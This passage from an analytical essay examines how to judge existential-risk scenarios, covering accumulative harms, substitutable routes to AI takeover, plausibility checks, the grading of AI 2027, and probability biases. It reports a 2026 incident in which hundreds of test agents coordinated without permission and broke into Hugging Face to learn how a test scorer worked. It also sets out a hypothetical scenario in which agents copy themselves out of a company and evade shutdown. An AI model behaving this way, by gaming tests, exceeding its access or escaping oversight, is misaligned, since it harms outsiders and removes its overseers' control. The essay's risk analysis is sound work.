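- **INTERACTION:** these harms will do far more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
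- **CATASTROPHE:** the combined damage will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports the second claim mostly by arguing that some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Responding to repeated attacks uses up money and staff, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people can shield themselves from the damage, so they have less reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

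From there he describes three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control of the world. Institutions could hand so many decisions to AI systems that people lose control without anyone seizing it. Or AI systems could deliberately take over. Bales thinks the polycrisis would make a takeover easier, though he doesn't offer it as an independent reason to expect one. An AI system that already held a good deal of power in a weakened society would need less ability to seize the rest and would risk less by trying.

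Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, frames the same general idea as two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligent AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently cripple its potential. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

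Her illustration, set in 2040, describes a catastrophe that no single disruption would have caused. Manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights have already left people distrustful and institutions fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

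The decisive and accumulative hypotheses can both end in collapse, but they differ in mechanism as well as speed. In the decisive case, one system causes the disruption and can reach almost every part of society, and nothing counteracts its growing influence. In the accumulative case, many systems each affect particular sectors, and society partly recovers along the way but is weaker after each recovery.

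To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or a permanent loss, Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid's effects showed. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Her scenario ends with wars and failed infrastructure, and doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries.

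Accumulation also affects how much concern a long list of harms justifies. Suppose, for illustration, that any three of Kasirzadeh's five kinds of disruption would leave society fragile enough for a trigger to destroy it. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so there are ten routes to that outcome. Each kind of disruption appears in six of them, and preventing one kind would leave only four. Because the routes overlap and each needs three disruptions and a trigger, they give much less reason for concern than ten dangers that could each destroy civilisation alone.

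### Substitution

In the usual story, a dangerous AI escapes from developers who try to contain it. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* describes two ways it could gain the same freedom without escaping. Its owners might release it because competitors were releasing theirs, because they trusted it, or because they were desperate. Or it might stay officially confined and only give advice, but be right so consistently that nobody in the company would risk their job by ignoring it.

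These routes are alternatives, since any one of them is enough to cause irreversible harm. They are also substitutes if closing one makes another more likely. A tightly contained AI system may earn its owners less, which gives them a reason to loosen the restrictions. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a system escapes and causes irreversible harm, a 2% chance that a system does so after its owners release it, and no chance of both. The total risk is 6%. Perfect containment would reduce it to 2% if the risk from release stayed the same, but if containment led more owners to release their systems and raised that risk to 5%, the total would fall only to 5%.

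Version 1c of the Production Web contains a political example. When some governments demand more information from automated companies, others relax their rules to attract those companies. The strict countries must then relax their own rules or lose influence. Much of the effect of the first regulations is to move the companies elsewhere, so an analyst who looked only at one strict country would wrongly count the route as closed.

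Other alternatives feed into one another. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

- Cheap computing power might accumulate before anyone finds a way to use it fully, so that a new algorithm could suddenly run on a vast scale.
- AI systems might design faster hardware, run on it, and use the extra speed to design the next generation.
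- AI systems might design more intelligent successors, which would do the same in turn.
- Society might gradually hand over its work and decisions.

Sotala stresses that his four routes are not mutually exclusive. For example, spare computing power could speed up the design of better hardware, and a system that had gained influence gradually could still become much more capable all at once. He concludes that blocking one route is not enough. But all four routes concern how an AI system gains power. A full scenario also needs the system to be free to act and to have goals that conflict with human interests. Each condition may be met in many ways, but all of them have to hold.

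The scenarios' endpoints need the same care. Sotala combines his alternatives into four sample scenarios. In one, AI secretly gathers resources and strikes. In another, people gradually come to depend on AI systems that make all the decisions. In a third, a company guided by an AI adviser becomes the dominant world power. In the fourth, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems attack early to keep rivals from getting ahead, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Humanity survives and keeps control, so this fourth scenario doesn't reach an existential endpoint unless the disorder helps a later system succeed, which Sotala also raises as a possibility.

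Sotala, Kasirzadeh and Bales all reject a single takeover story, but they structure their accounts differently. Sotala offers alternatives at each stage, any one of which is enough. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis needs several disruptions to combine. In Bales's account, the harms combine first and then lead to any of three outcomes. Showing that AI could never escape from a secure laboratory would rule out one of the ways it gains freedom in Sotala's account, but would hardly change Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. The accumulative hypothesis would lose its central step if societies were shown to recover reliably between disruptions, though Sotala's story of a secret strike would be mostly unaffected.

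### Change one step, actor or date

To help find what a set of scenarios shares, an analyst can change one step, actor or date in a scenario, follow the consequences forward, and check whether the endpoint still occurs. If it does, the analyst looks for what caused it despite the change. If it doesn't, the scenario depended on the part that changed.

Critch's two "Flash War" stories differ in one step. In both, two countries monitor each other's weapons, and a false alarm leads to war. Each country's system retaliates automatically in one story, while in the other, people watch the system under public orders to retaliate. The people don't prevent the war because their orders require them to act as the machine would. Both wars depend on the promise of immediate retaliation. If the orders told people to wait for confirmation from a second sensor, a single false alarm might lead to nothing.

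Changing which countries fight in a scenario can also change where the explosions happen, even if the analyst doesn't intend it. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports modelling results, presented at a conference, which suggest that a fairly small war between those countries could harm the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation, as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. The explosions would be closer to the tropics, where the models show greater damage to the ozone layer. This result concerns only ozone, so it doesn't show that the two wars would carry similar risks of famine or extinction.

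A scenario's assumptions can go out of date. The National Academies point out that many earlier studies of nuclear winter assumed the combatants would use tens of thousands of powerful warheads, an arsenal no country now has. Some also assumed that each side would fire everything it had, whereas about half is more likely. The Academies suggest 2,000 warheads as a baseline for a large war today. A scenario written for 1985 therefore can't be reused unchanged in 2026. An updated version may still lead to the same result, since Andrew Ross cites later work in which a war with today's smaller arsenals cooled the planet at least as much as the last ice age. That work, however, depends on the disputed claim that soot would rise high enough to cause such cooling.

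Changing the spacing of events is often the most revealing way to vary an accumulative scenario. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario depends much more on society's fragility than on what triggers the blackout, which strikes before society has recovered from earlier harms. If the economic upheaval came twenty years before the cyberattack, governments might have had time to create jobs and rebuild trust. Replacing the cyberattack with a solar storm would change little, because an equally long blackout would strike an equally fragile society.

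### When the author supplies the convergence

Critch's three Production Web stories differ in their early steps but end with the same sentence about farmland, water and oxygen. That suits his purpose, which was to draw attention to a pressure that persists when different actors take different roles. But because he gave all three stories the same ending, they are not three separate pieces of evidence that the pressure leads to extinction.

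The same problem affects any set of scenarios that an analyst builds backwards from an endpoint. Every branch of a fault tree leads to the top because the analyst left out everything that led elsewhere. The number of such scenarios depends on how hard the analyst searched, so a list of twenty doesn't show how likely extinction is.

Assumptions can have the same effect less visibly. Bales says that he discusses how AI could go wrong and sets aside its benefits, such as the chance that it will help the defenders of computer networks more than the attackers. This is a reasonable way to show that a danger deserves study, but it can't show that the harms will outweigh the benefits. He also suggests that his model and Kasirzadeh's strengthen each other because they use different framings and evidence. They do, to the extent that their evidence differs, but both cite Covid to show how crises spread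 or exhaust institutions. Neither Bales's model nor Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario gives AI a part in repairing the damage, and because both leave this out, their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

One remedy is to let a critic choose what to change. Critch's commenters did something close to this when they asked what would happen if AI advisers told governments the truth about where automation was heading. One argued that a few powerful countries have a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI industry, that they have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and that they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. In that version, they agree to slow down and the scenario doesn't reach its endpoint. Critch was less confident that they would manage it. The disagreement is then about whether a few governments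 could reach a bargain in time. That question is narrower than whether competition destroys humanity, and the history of arms control has some bearing on it.

Another remedy is to give several writers the same starting point without telling them the endpoint. Their stories would still reflect what they had read and what they feared. But if many of the stories reached extinction through a step that each writer could defend, the analyst would have better reason to think the convergence came from the subject rather than the exercise.

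Scenarios that share a step can also fail together. Suppose ten different disasters kill most people by destroying cities, trade and electricity. Each leads to extinction only if the scattered groups that depend least on those systems also die. Good evidence that some of these groups would survive and have children would refute all ten as extinction scenarios, even if every earlier step were sound. Billions of people would still die in each disaster, and the survivors might never be able to rebuild.

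How well dispersal protects people depends on the mechanism. Distance helps against a blackout, and against a pandemic if the pathogen never arrives. It helps less against lost sunlight, because soot in the stratosphere spreads far beyond the war zone, although some regions cool much more than others in the Exeter simulation. In that case, food may be the more important shared barrier. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a post on the EA Forum, describes ALLFED's research on foods that could make up for a severe global shortfall, and calls for field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions.

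Dispersal doesn't protect people if AI systems hunt down survivors or machines use up the oxygen everyone breathes. A scenario that overcomes dispersal in one of these ways needs evidence for that specific step. In the Production Web, that step appears in the final sentence, and changing which jobs disappear first adds no evidence for it.

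## Judge the plausibility of each scenario

A scenario's *plausibility* depends on how much supports each causal step and how well the steps fit together, and is separate from its probability. Readers judging the plausibility of the Production Web, for example, have to decide whether anything supports its last step, in which machines use up the oxygen people breathe.

### Plausible and probable

A detailed scenario is improbable even when each step in it is plausible, as Yudkowsky and Soares warned about their own story. In twenty coin tosses, for example, no single result is unusual, but the chance of getting any particular sequence is about one in a million.

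An event can also be probable even if no one has a plausible story of how it would happen. An economist may be almost certain that a recession will happen within thirty years without having a convincing explanation of what will cause it. Wack's planners at Shell claimed this kind of knowledge about the 1973 oil disruption.

Plausibility limits what probability an analyst can reasonably assign to a scenario. If a necessary step contradicts well-tested physics, the scenario's probability is close to zero. If nobody has studied the step, its probability could be high or low.

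Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They propose indications for judging this and illustrate them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. They also argue that the standard for a scenario depends on its use. A story meant to start a discussion can therefore pass with less evidence than one meant to justify a large public expense. *Understanding “plausibility”* reports no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, adds that people's assessments vary with the method used to build the scenario.

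Many planners ask for plausible futures because they fear that asking for probable ones would tie people to past experience. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the choice of word has this effect. During the coronavirus pandemic, they showed participants diagrams of the forces behind an outcome, such as deaths from further waves of the virus in Britain, and asked for a very low and a very high value. They asked one group for extreme values that were still "probable", another for values that were still "plausible", and a third for "surprising" ones. Answers from the "probable" and "plausible" groups did not differ significantly, while those from the "surprising" group were more extreme.

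The participants estimated single quantities, so the result may not apply to people who examine a causal chain step by step. But it suggests that analysts who want to hear about extreme outcomes should ask experts what would surprise them.

Specialists can also mistake the unfamiliar for the implausible. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote scenarios that accounted for commercial spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought it unrealistic that private companies would fly people into space, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own. In 2020, a SpaceX capsule carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. The fact that a step in a scenario has never happened is therefore not a good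 enough reason to reject it.

### The dispute over attaching probabilities

Planners who follow Kahn and Wack refuse to attach probabilities to scenarios. Millett, who disagrees with them, sets out their reasons. If one scenario is labelled the most likely, managers may neglect the others, even though an unlikely one may be the most threatening. Numbers also make judgements look more precise than they are. And teams can usually agree on which futures are plausible but rarely on how probable each one is. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, adds that past frequencies have well-known drawbacks as a guide to the future.

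Millett answers from his experience of more than a hundred scenario projects, mostly with software that combined experts' probabilities. He found that when scenarios have no probabilities, people favour the ones that interest them, which tend to reflect the company's culture and hopes. Having to give a probability makes people explain their reasoning, so colleagues can criticise it, and they can revise the number as news arrives. Millett ran a company that did this kind of work, and he doesn't compare the results of scenario projects with and without probabilities. He recommends probabilities only where a team has the time to work them out and is comfortable using them.

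Climate researchers had a similar dispute. In 2000, a special report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, described 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. Critics replied that policymakers need probabilities to make good decisions, and would make their own politically motivated estimates if experts offered none. *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) defended studying all the potential outcomes over guessing which was most likely. Nakicenovic had led the special report.

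He and three other researchers later proposed a method that requires fewer probabilities. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual approach as "predict-then-act", in which experts settle the probabilities and policymakers then choose the option with the best expected result. The paper recommends that analysts also work in the other direction. They start with a policy, look for conditions in which it would do badly, and ask how probable those conditions would have to be to justify choosing a different policy.

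Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on emergency food production, which would prevent $2 trillion of harm if harvests failed worldwide. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is above 0.5%. Two experts who put the chance at 1% and 10% can both support the spending without resolving their disagreement, but an expert who puts it at 0.1% can't support it.

Someone still has to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.5%. Lempert and colleagues accept that their approach also depends on subjective choices, such as which models and policies to consider. They think predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can firmly define the limits of a problem.

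Anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing extinction relies on a view of its probability, even if they never state it. A government that spends nothing on a danger is in effect treating it as too unlikely, or too hard to prevent, to justify the money. But a probability estimate has little support if nobody has first checked whether the scenario's steps are plausible. Ramírez and Selin (2014) argue in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* that planners should combine plausibility and probability in more ways instead of choosing between them, though they call their proposals tentative. One sensible way is to check the steps first and estimate probabilities afterwards.

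### A link-by-link procedure

In one scenario, a huge volcanic eruption dims the sun, harvests fail around the world, states short of food go to war, and civilisation permanently collapses. An analyst can check the plausibility of this scenario in six steps.

1. **State each causal link.** "Harvests fail" is too vague to check. "Three years of reduced sunlight cut world grain production by at least half" is a claim that evidence could support or contradict.
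2. **Ask for a mechanism, a precedent or a measurement.** A mechanism explains how one event would cause the next, a precedent shows that something similar has happened, and a measurement shows how large the effect would be.
3. **Check that the links are consistent.** If famine leaves governments too weak to keep order at home, the writer has to explain how they can fight long wars abroad.
4. **Name the barriers and explain why each fails.** Here they include food stores, rationing, trade and foods that need little sunlight.
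5. **List rival continuations.** Hungry states might fight, but they might also share supplies, or close their borders and wait.
6. **State what would count against the story.** Field trials in which crops grew well under dim light would weaken the second link.

The first step also makes a scenario easier for others to examine. Chermack and colleagues describe a review of climate scenarios from 24 major Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or what they assumed, which meant they could choose favourable futures without investors noticing.

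In the second step, the analyst should ask how much of a scenario a precedent covers. After Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815, a cold summer in 1816 ruined harvests in parts of Europe and North America. This is a precedent for an eruption causing food shortages on two continents, but not for a famine that ends civilisation.

Consistency can't replace evidence, because an entirely invented story can be consistent. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, a study of methods for intelligence analysts, treated plausibility and coherence as separate measures of scenario quality.

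Barriers may fail for a common reason or for several different ones. Government panic might explain why both rationing and trade failed, but not why foods that grow without sunlight did. Listing other ways the scenario could continue similarly tests the links between its events. A writer who can't explain why war is more likely than sharing has shown only that war is possible.

The last step works best if some of the observations could come early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the AI company Anthropic's prediction that very powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says the prediction would have been better if it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions, so that people could check progress before the final date.

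Later links are harder to judge than earlier ones. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls this difficulty "plausibility squared". He points out in *(Im)Plausibility2* that people assessing a future scenario have to judge what is plausible in an imagined world that is itself only a more or less plausible successor to the present one. Whether starving states would go to war, for example, depends on which governments, armies and trade routes had survived the famine. The analyst has to make assumptions about these before judging the link, and should write those assumptions down.

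### Evidence for one link: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems.

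OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in the attack, and their written reasoning shows they knew it was outside their assigned tasks. Many of the agents had begun looking for ways to cheat because a flaw in the test made their tasks impossible.

An early report in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better result on a test.

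Many AI scenarios include a step in which AI systems coordinate without permission and harm outsiders. The intrusion is strong evidence that this can happen, and with hundreds of agents at once. It also shows that one containment barrier, the isolation of agents from one another, failed. But it doesn't establish the later steps. The agents' aim apparently concerned only a single test, so the incident doesn't show that AI systems will pursue power for years. It also doesn't show that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down, or do enough damage to threaten civilisation.

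The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. These limits make the account of the agents' motives less certain, but they give little reason to doubt that the attack happened.

Evidence for the first link in a chain may add little to the probability of the whole chain. Let *p* be the probability of the first link and *q* the probability that all the later links follow if it occurs. The probability of the whole chain is *p* × *q*. Suppose an analyst gave the first link a 50% chance and the rest of the chain a 1% chance, for a total of 0.5%. Proof that the first link will occur raises *p* to 100% and the total to 1%. It can't raise the total any further unless it also changes *q*.

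The intrusion might change *q* in either direction. Agents that coordinated once on this scale might coordinate on something worse more easily than expected. But OpenAI now has a reason to isolate its agents better and monitor them more closely, so a second attempt might face stronger barriers. An analyst has to consider both effects before deciding how much the incident should change the estimate for the whole chain.

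### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of the few AI scenarios with enough dates and figures to score. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate coding and then the rest of AI research during 2027, and develop into superintelligence. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

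In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific ones is valuable even if each is unlikely. He and his co-authors tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. Its overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. A median estimate is the date that a forecaster thinks an event is as likely to come before as after.

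In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first months with events. They expressed each numerical result as a pace, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Some of the results were:

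| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65% depends on how the results are averaged. The 15 predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power. Averaging by category keeps that subject from dominating and gives results between 58% and 66%. The people who made the predictions also graded them, although they published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

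The choice of baseline also matters. The length of coding task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in a central projection from a 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph that the model's developers originally published with an error.

Another low score was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it was made before METR published a trial in which software developers took longer over tasks when they could use AI coding tools. Much of the low score therefore reflects a mistaken starting point and is weaker evidence of how quickly the effect grew. A later reply on the blog Second Thoughts reports that revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

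If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the story's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Their own forecasts had shifted later during 2025, and at the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

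This use of the grade assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed, but in some ways they were on a different path. A company with a nine-month lead could pause for several months to investigate a dangerous system and still be ahead, but a company with a one-month lead would probably fall behind. The error about the size of the lead may therefore affect the scenario's ending more than the error about coding scores.

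The catastrophic and peaceful versions of *AI 2027* share the same 2025, so even a perfect score for that year would have been little evidence about the ending. An observation favours one outcome only if it was more likely on the way to that outcome than on the way to the others. Suppose a reader gives the catastrophic ending a 10% chance, and thinks that results this close to the scenario had an 80% chance if the world was heading for that ending and a 60% chance otherwise. The results should then raise the reader's estimate to about 13%. If both chances were 80%, the estimate should not change.

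People who agree about the early steps can also disagree about what those steps lead to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts the forecasts of Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company. A crucial difference is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards AI that can do almost any human job, so rising scores would not settle their disagreement.

Kokotajlo's earlier record gives some support to his technical forecasts. In 2021, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, says that he got almost everything right, with some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did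 not happen. That last error was about how the technology would affect society, and the later parts of *AI 2027* depend on many more predictions of that kind, including how governments and companies would respond to signs of danger.

### A worked example

The following scenario is short enough to check in full. Its endpoint is the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2050.

*An AI company runs thousands of agents on its own research. Some of them coordinate in secret to get around a restriction and copy themselves to computers outside the company. Attempts to shut the copies down fail. Over the following years they gain money and computing power, and businesses and governments come to depend on services they run. By 2050, people have permanently lost meaningful influence over their future.*

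| Link | Evidence | Gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents coordinate without permission | The July 2026 intrusion | Whether this happens in ordinary work as well as in tests | Years of close monitoring at several companies without another case |
| 2. They copy themselves elsewhere and keep running | In the intrusion, agents reached another company's systems | They would also have to copy a whole model and find hardware to run it | Capable agents repeatedly fail at this in realistic tests |
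| 3. Attempts to shut them down fail | None from the intrusion, where activity fell after many agents' runs ended | Whether copies could evade companies and governments that were looking for them | Defenders find every copy in realistic exercises |
| 4. They seek power for years | The argument that power is useful for almost any goal | The agents in July seemed to want a test result | Agents reliably stop such efforts when a task ends |
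| 5. People come to depend on them | Companies have competitive reasons to automate, as Critch argues | Why customers would not switch to systems that people control | Customers can easily replace one AI service with another |
| 6. The loss of influence is permanent | Argument only | Why no later generation could regain control | A workable plan for running essential services without the copies |

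The first link has the best evidence. The second has some, because breaking into a computer system is part of copying a model to it. The intrusion does not directly support the remaining four links, and the writer has yet to supply either evidence or an argument for the last. The scenario is plausible enough to justify testing whether defenders could find and remove escaped copies, but too incomplete to support the claim that disempowerment is the expected result of an escape.

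The table treats each link separately, so the analyst still has to check whether they fit together. The copies need electricity, computer chips and repairs, all of which people supply. In the third link people are trying to shut the copies down, but in the fifth they are paying for the copies' services. The copies might hide who runs the services, which would mean keeping a secret for years from banks, suppliers and investigators. Or some companies and governments might knowingly protect the copies because they profit from them, which would mean defending the copies against other powerful people. The writer should choose one version, because each needs different evidence.

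Different barriers also have to fail at different links. Containment fails in the second link and intervention fails in the third. In the fifth, regulators fail to limit how much essential services depend on systems that nobody can inspect. A clever method of hiding might explain the first two failures, but it would explain the regulators' failure only if the copies had also hidden who ran the services.

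Finally, the analyst lists what else could happen. After the first link, the company might discover the messages and stop the agents. After the third, a few copies might survive for years as a nuisance, as some computer worms have, stealing money or computing time without gaining wider power. After the fifth, AI systems under human control might outcompete the copies. The nuisance outcome is the most serious alternative because it includes all of the first three links. To make disempowerment more credible than a lasting nuisance, the writer would need evidence that surviving copies would keep seeking power and that people would come to depend on them.

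## Ask for probabilities without common errors

The story about escaped AI agents can't be more probable than permanent disempowerment by 2050 from any cause, because the broader event includes the story and every other route to the same endpoint. Yet people who read a detailed story often give it a higher probability than other people give the broader event. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*. Sets of scenarios can lead to a second error. Listing several ways an event could happen, which psychologists call *unpacking* the event, often leads people to judge it more likely, although the event is the same.

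The two errors need different corrections. Adding a detail to a story cannot raise its probability, so an estimate that rises is wrong. If listing the possible cases raises an estimate, the earlier estimate may have been too low because the person forgot some of them.

### How detail raises an estimate

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The first group's answers averaged 0.14%, and the second group's averaged 0.47%. A suspension that comes with an invasion is still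 a suspension, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first.

The average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was likewise higher when the question added a dramatic rise in prices (0.36%) than when it didn't (0.22%). Tversky and Kahneman suggested that mentioning a cause makes people think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%, but a forecaster who has just been thinking about the 30% may find 0.3% too low.

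Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may also have been alerted to a possibility the others missed. If the others had not thought of an invasion, their 0.14% may have been too low, which would be a failure of imagination more than of logic. But Tversky and Kahneman also found individuals who made the logical error. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question.

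The error rate dropped to 25% when the researchers asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55. An analyst can likewise ask for the probability of each added event separately before asking for the combination.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed if the earlier steps do, has a 48% chance of success. If a laboratory has seven independent safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 52%. The plan's success may still feel more likely than a safeguard failure. This bias could lead people to overestimate the probability of a single vivid pathway to extinction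 and underestimate the probability of an outcome that many improbable pathways share.

### The dispute over energy storylines

Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this psychology to energy forecasting in 2008. Climate researchers had been describing future energy use and emissions through a few detailed storylines. Morgan and Keith argued that each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable to most readers and makes other ways of reaching the same result harder for them to imagine. A reader with four vivid storylines may therefore underestimate how widely emissions could vary.

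Scenario planners reply that people neglect unfamiliar futures until someone describes one. Wack's managers expected business as usual, and NASA's leaders dismissed commercial spaceflight even after their own planners had described it. A numerical range alone might have persuaded them even less. Tversky and Kahneman partly agreed. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that relying mainly on them to assess probabilities could be highly misleading.

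The two positions are compatible if the analyst uses stories to find pathways, then leaves out the details when asking for probabilities. For instance, the expert would estimate the probability of "a war that blocks sunlight for years", with no mention of the radar fault or the Baltic.

### Support theory and unpacking

Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect of lists in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is:

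P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone feels that the evidence gives 1 unit of support to human extinction by 2100 and 19 units to survival. They judge the probability of extinction to be 1/20, or 5%. Reading a list can change this judgment without changing the actual risk. A list of possible causes of extinction might raise the support for extinction to 3 units, which raises the judged probability to 3/22, or about 14%. A list of ways to survive might instead double the support for survival to 38 units, which lowers the judged probability to 1/39, or about 3%.

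*Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) summarises a study by Tversky and Koehler in which people gave a higher probability to death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause than to death from any natural cause, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. The longer description may remind people of causes they had overlooked, or make familiar causes more prominent in their minds.

In a related pattern, people who judge each case separately often give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people that a university student was definitely taking one of four social science majors, and named one course the student had taken. The participants then judged the probability of each major. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but only seven people had an average total of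 100% or less. Psychologists call this *subadditivity*, because people judge the whole to be less probable than the sum of its parts.

The totals were higher when the course suited all four majors, as statistics did, than when it suited none of them well, as physics did. Support can rise for every major at once, but one major can only become more probable if another becomes less so. News that governments are growing weaker might similarly lead someone to raise their estimates for war, pandemics and AI disasters together. All three could properly rise, because survival would become less likely. But if the person supposes that extinction has happened and asks which cause was responsible, the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

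### The search planners

Experience doesn't remove these effects. Hill studied 32 men who were trained in planning searches for lost people and had taken part in an average of 76 search and rescue incidents. He gave them a map and a fictional case about a deer hunter missing in the woods of Nova Scotia. Streams and lakes enclosed most of the 29-square-kilometre search area. The planners estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the area and the probability that he had left it. Hill then asked half of them to judge five sections of the area one by one, and the other half to judge five ways the hunter could have got out. Everyone then repeated their first two estimates.

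| Estimates that the hunter had left the area | Before the list | After the list |
|---|---|---|
| Planners who judged sections inside it | 16% | 14% |
| Planners who judged ways out of it | 19% | 22% |

The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant. Only 11 of the 32 planners, however, raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. Eight of those 11 were among the 16 most experienced planners, but with so few people this could be chance.

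The separate estimates moved much further. Planners who judged the five ways out gave probabilities that added up to 72% on average, nearly four times the 19% they had given for leaving the area at all. For those who judged the five sections, the average sum was 107%. So two analysts could get very different results from the same planner if one added up the parts and the other asked for the total again. The second total may have stayed low partly because the planners wanted to be consistent with their first figure. Since the hunter was fictional, the study can't show which figure was closer to the truth.

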